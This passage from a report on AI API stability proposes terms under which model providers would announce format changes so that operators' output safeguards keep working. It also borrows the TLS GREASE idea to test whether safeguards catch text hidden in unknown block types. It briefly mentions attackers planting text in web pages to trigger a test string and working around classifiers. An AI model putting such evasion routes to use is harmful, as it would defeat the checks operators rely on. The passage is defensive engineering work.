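The software project OGX has a published policy on API stability that model providers could follow. Its releases have three-part numbers such as 1.4.2. A release that changes only the last number can't change the types of data that a stable endpoint returns, and breaking changes in a release with a new middle number need approval and an announcement. Stable endpoints must also have conformance tests. A model provider could similarly add new block types only in releases with a new middle number, which operators could install when ready.

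The following terms would cover most of the failures in the earlier sections:

1. The provider lists every field and event that can carry text the model reads or writes, and marks which of them hold encrypted text.
2. It gives 30 days' notice before text appears in a new place in responses to customers who haven't turned on the feature. For urgent security fixes, it may give notice on the same day.
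3. Notices go to a machine-readable feed and to a technical contact of the customer's choice, who may work for the safeguard vendor.
4. A full model name refers to the same model until retirement. After that, requests fail and do not go to another model.
5. Each response includes an identifier that changes whenever the provider changes anything that can alter the model's answers, including encoders and watermarks.
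6. The provider offers a test mode that returns each documented block and event type on request.
7. If the provider breaks one of these terms, the customer may keep using the previous version for 60 days where that is technically possible.

The second and fourth terms matter most because they prevent the failures that are hardest to notice. The fifth would replace many of the statistical tests for model changes, though the customer would have to trust the provider to change the identifier. Operators would also soon learn to ignore an identifier that changed with every trivial adjustment.

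### The providers' case

Providers have good reasons to avoid long commitments. Old models occupy hardware that new ones need, which is the reason Anthropic gives for retiring them. Anthropic also acknowledges that researchers lose access to retired models for ongoing studies. Microsoft names a replacement only 90 to 120 days before a model retires, because a replacement chosen earlier might no longer be the best one when customers have to move.

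The objection about speed is weaker for the second term, because most new features are opt-in and a provider could release those as fast as it does now. The 30 days would apply only to text that appears in responses to customers who didn't ask for it.

Advance notice is harder to give for security fixes, because announcing that a loophole will close in 30 days gives attackers 30 days to use it. OpenAI and Microsoft both reserve the right to retire models faster for safety or compliance reasons. But a provider can sometimes phase in a defense. Anthropic first enforced its check on conversation histories for new accounts, where it sees the most abuse, and extended it to all accounts about ten weeks later, with Claude Fable 5.2. This gave established customers time to find out whether their redaction would cause errors.

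Providers also have to keep some details of their defenses secret, because attackers could work around the classifiers if they knew what triggers them. This is a good reason not to explain every change in a model's refusals, but it hardly applies to message formats. Anyone with an API key can see where the text is in a message, so a list of formats would tell attackers little they couldn't find out in an afternoon.

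However much a provider promises, customers will come to rely on behavior it hasn't promised, an observation known as Hyrum's law. Each additional promise also makes the service harder to improve. For example, a provider that guaranteed the size of its stream events could no longer enlarge them to protect users' privacy.

### Varying what nobody has promised

A provider can also stop customers from relying on unpromised behavior by varying it on purpose. TLS, the encryption protocol that protects most web traffic, has a mechanism for this called GREASE, which David Benjamin of Google described in RFC 8701 (2020).

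When a browser opens a TLS connection, it sends the server lists of the options it supports. The server is supposed to ignore any option it doesn't know, but some servers broke off the connection instead. Nobody noticed while browsers sent only familiar options, and by the time somebody tried to introduce a new one, the faulty servers were widespread. With GREASE, the browser adds meaningless values to its lists, chosen at random from a reserved set. A faulty server then fails as soon as its developers test it with such a browser, when the mistake is still easy to fix.

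Model providers could do this for several of the behaviors in this report:

- They could shuffle the order of fields in each response.
- They could vary the number of tokens per stream event between, say, 1 and 18. A developer whose buffer counted events would see the checks come at irregular intervals on the first day.
- They could sometimes put an empty block before the answer, which would break any parser that reads only the first block.

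Random variation makes faults harder to reproduce, and an outage caused on purpose is hard to explain to a customer. A provider could limit the variation to test accounts at first. Hyrum's law can still apply, because users may come to depend on the variation itself, as some programs did with randomized hash tables.

Copying GREASE directly would do harm for new block types, because software passes GREASE by ignoring what it doesn't recognize, so a safeguard that skipped every unknown block would pass. Instead, the operator could send a sentence of its choice with a special header, and the provider would return that sentence inside a block with a random, invented type. A safeguard would pass if it found the sentence or raised an alarm about the unknown block. An attacker couldn't trigger this test by hiding text in a web page, as was possible with Anthropic's old test string for refusals,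 because the test would depend on a header.

An operator can simulate such a block with a stub, but the provider's version would also test the gateway and the production settings. It would cost the provider little, since no model has to run, and it wouldn't commit the provider to any future format.
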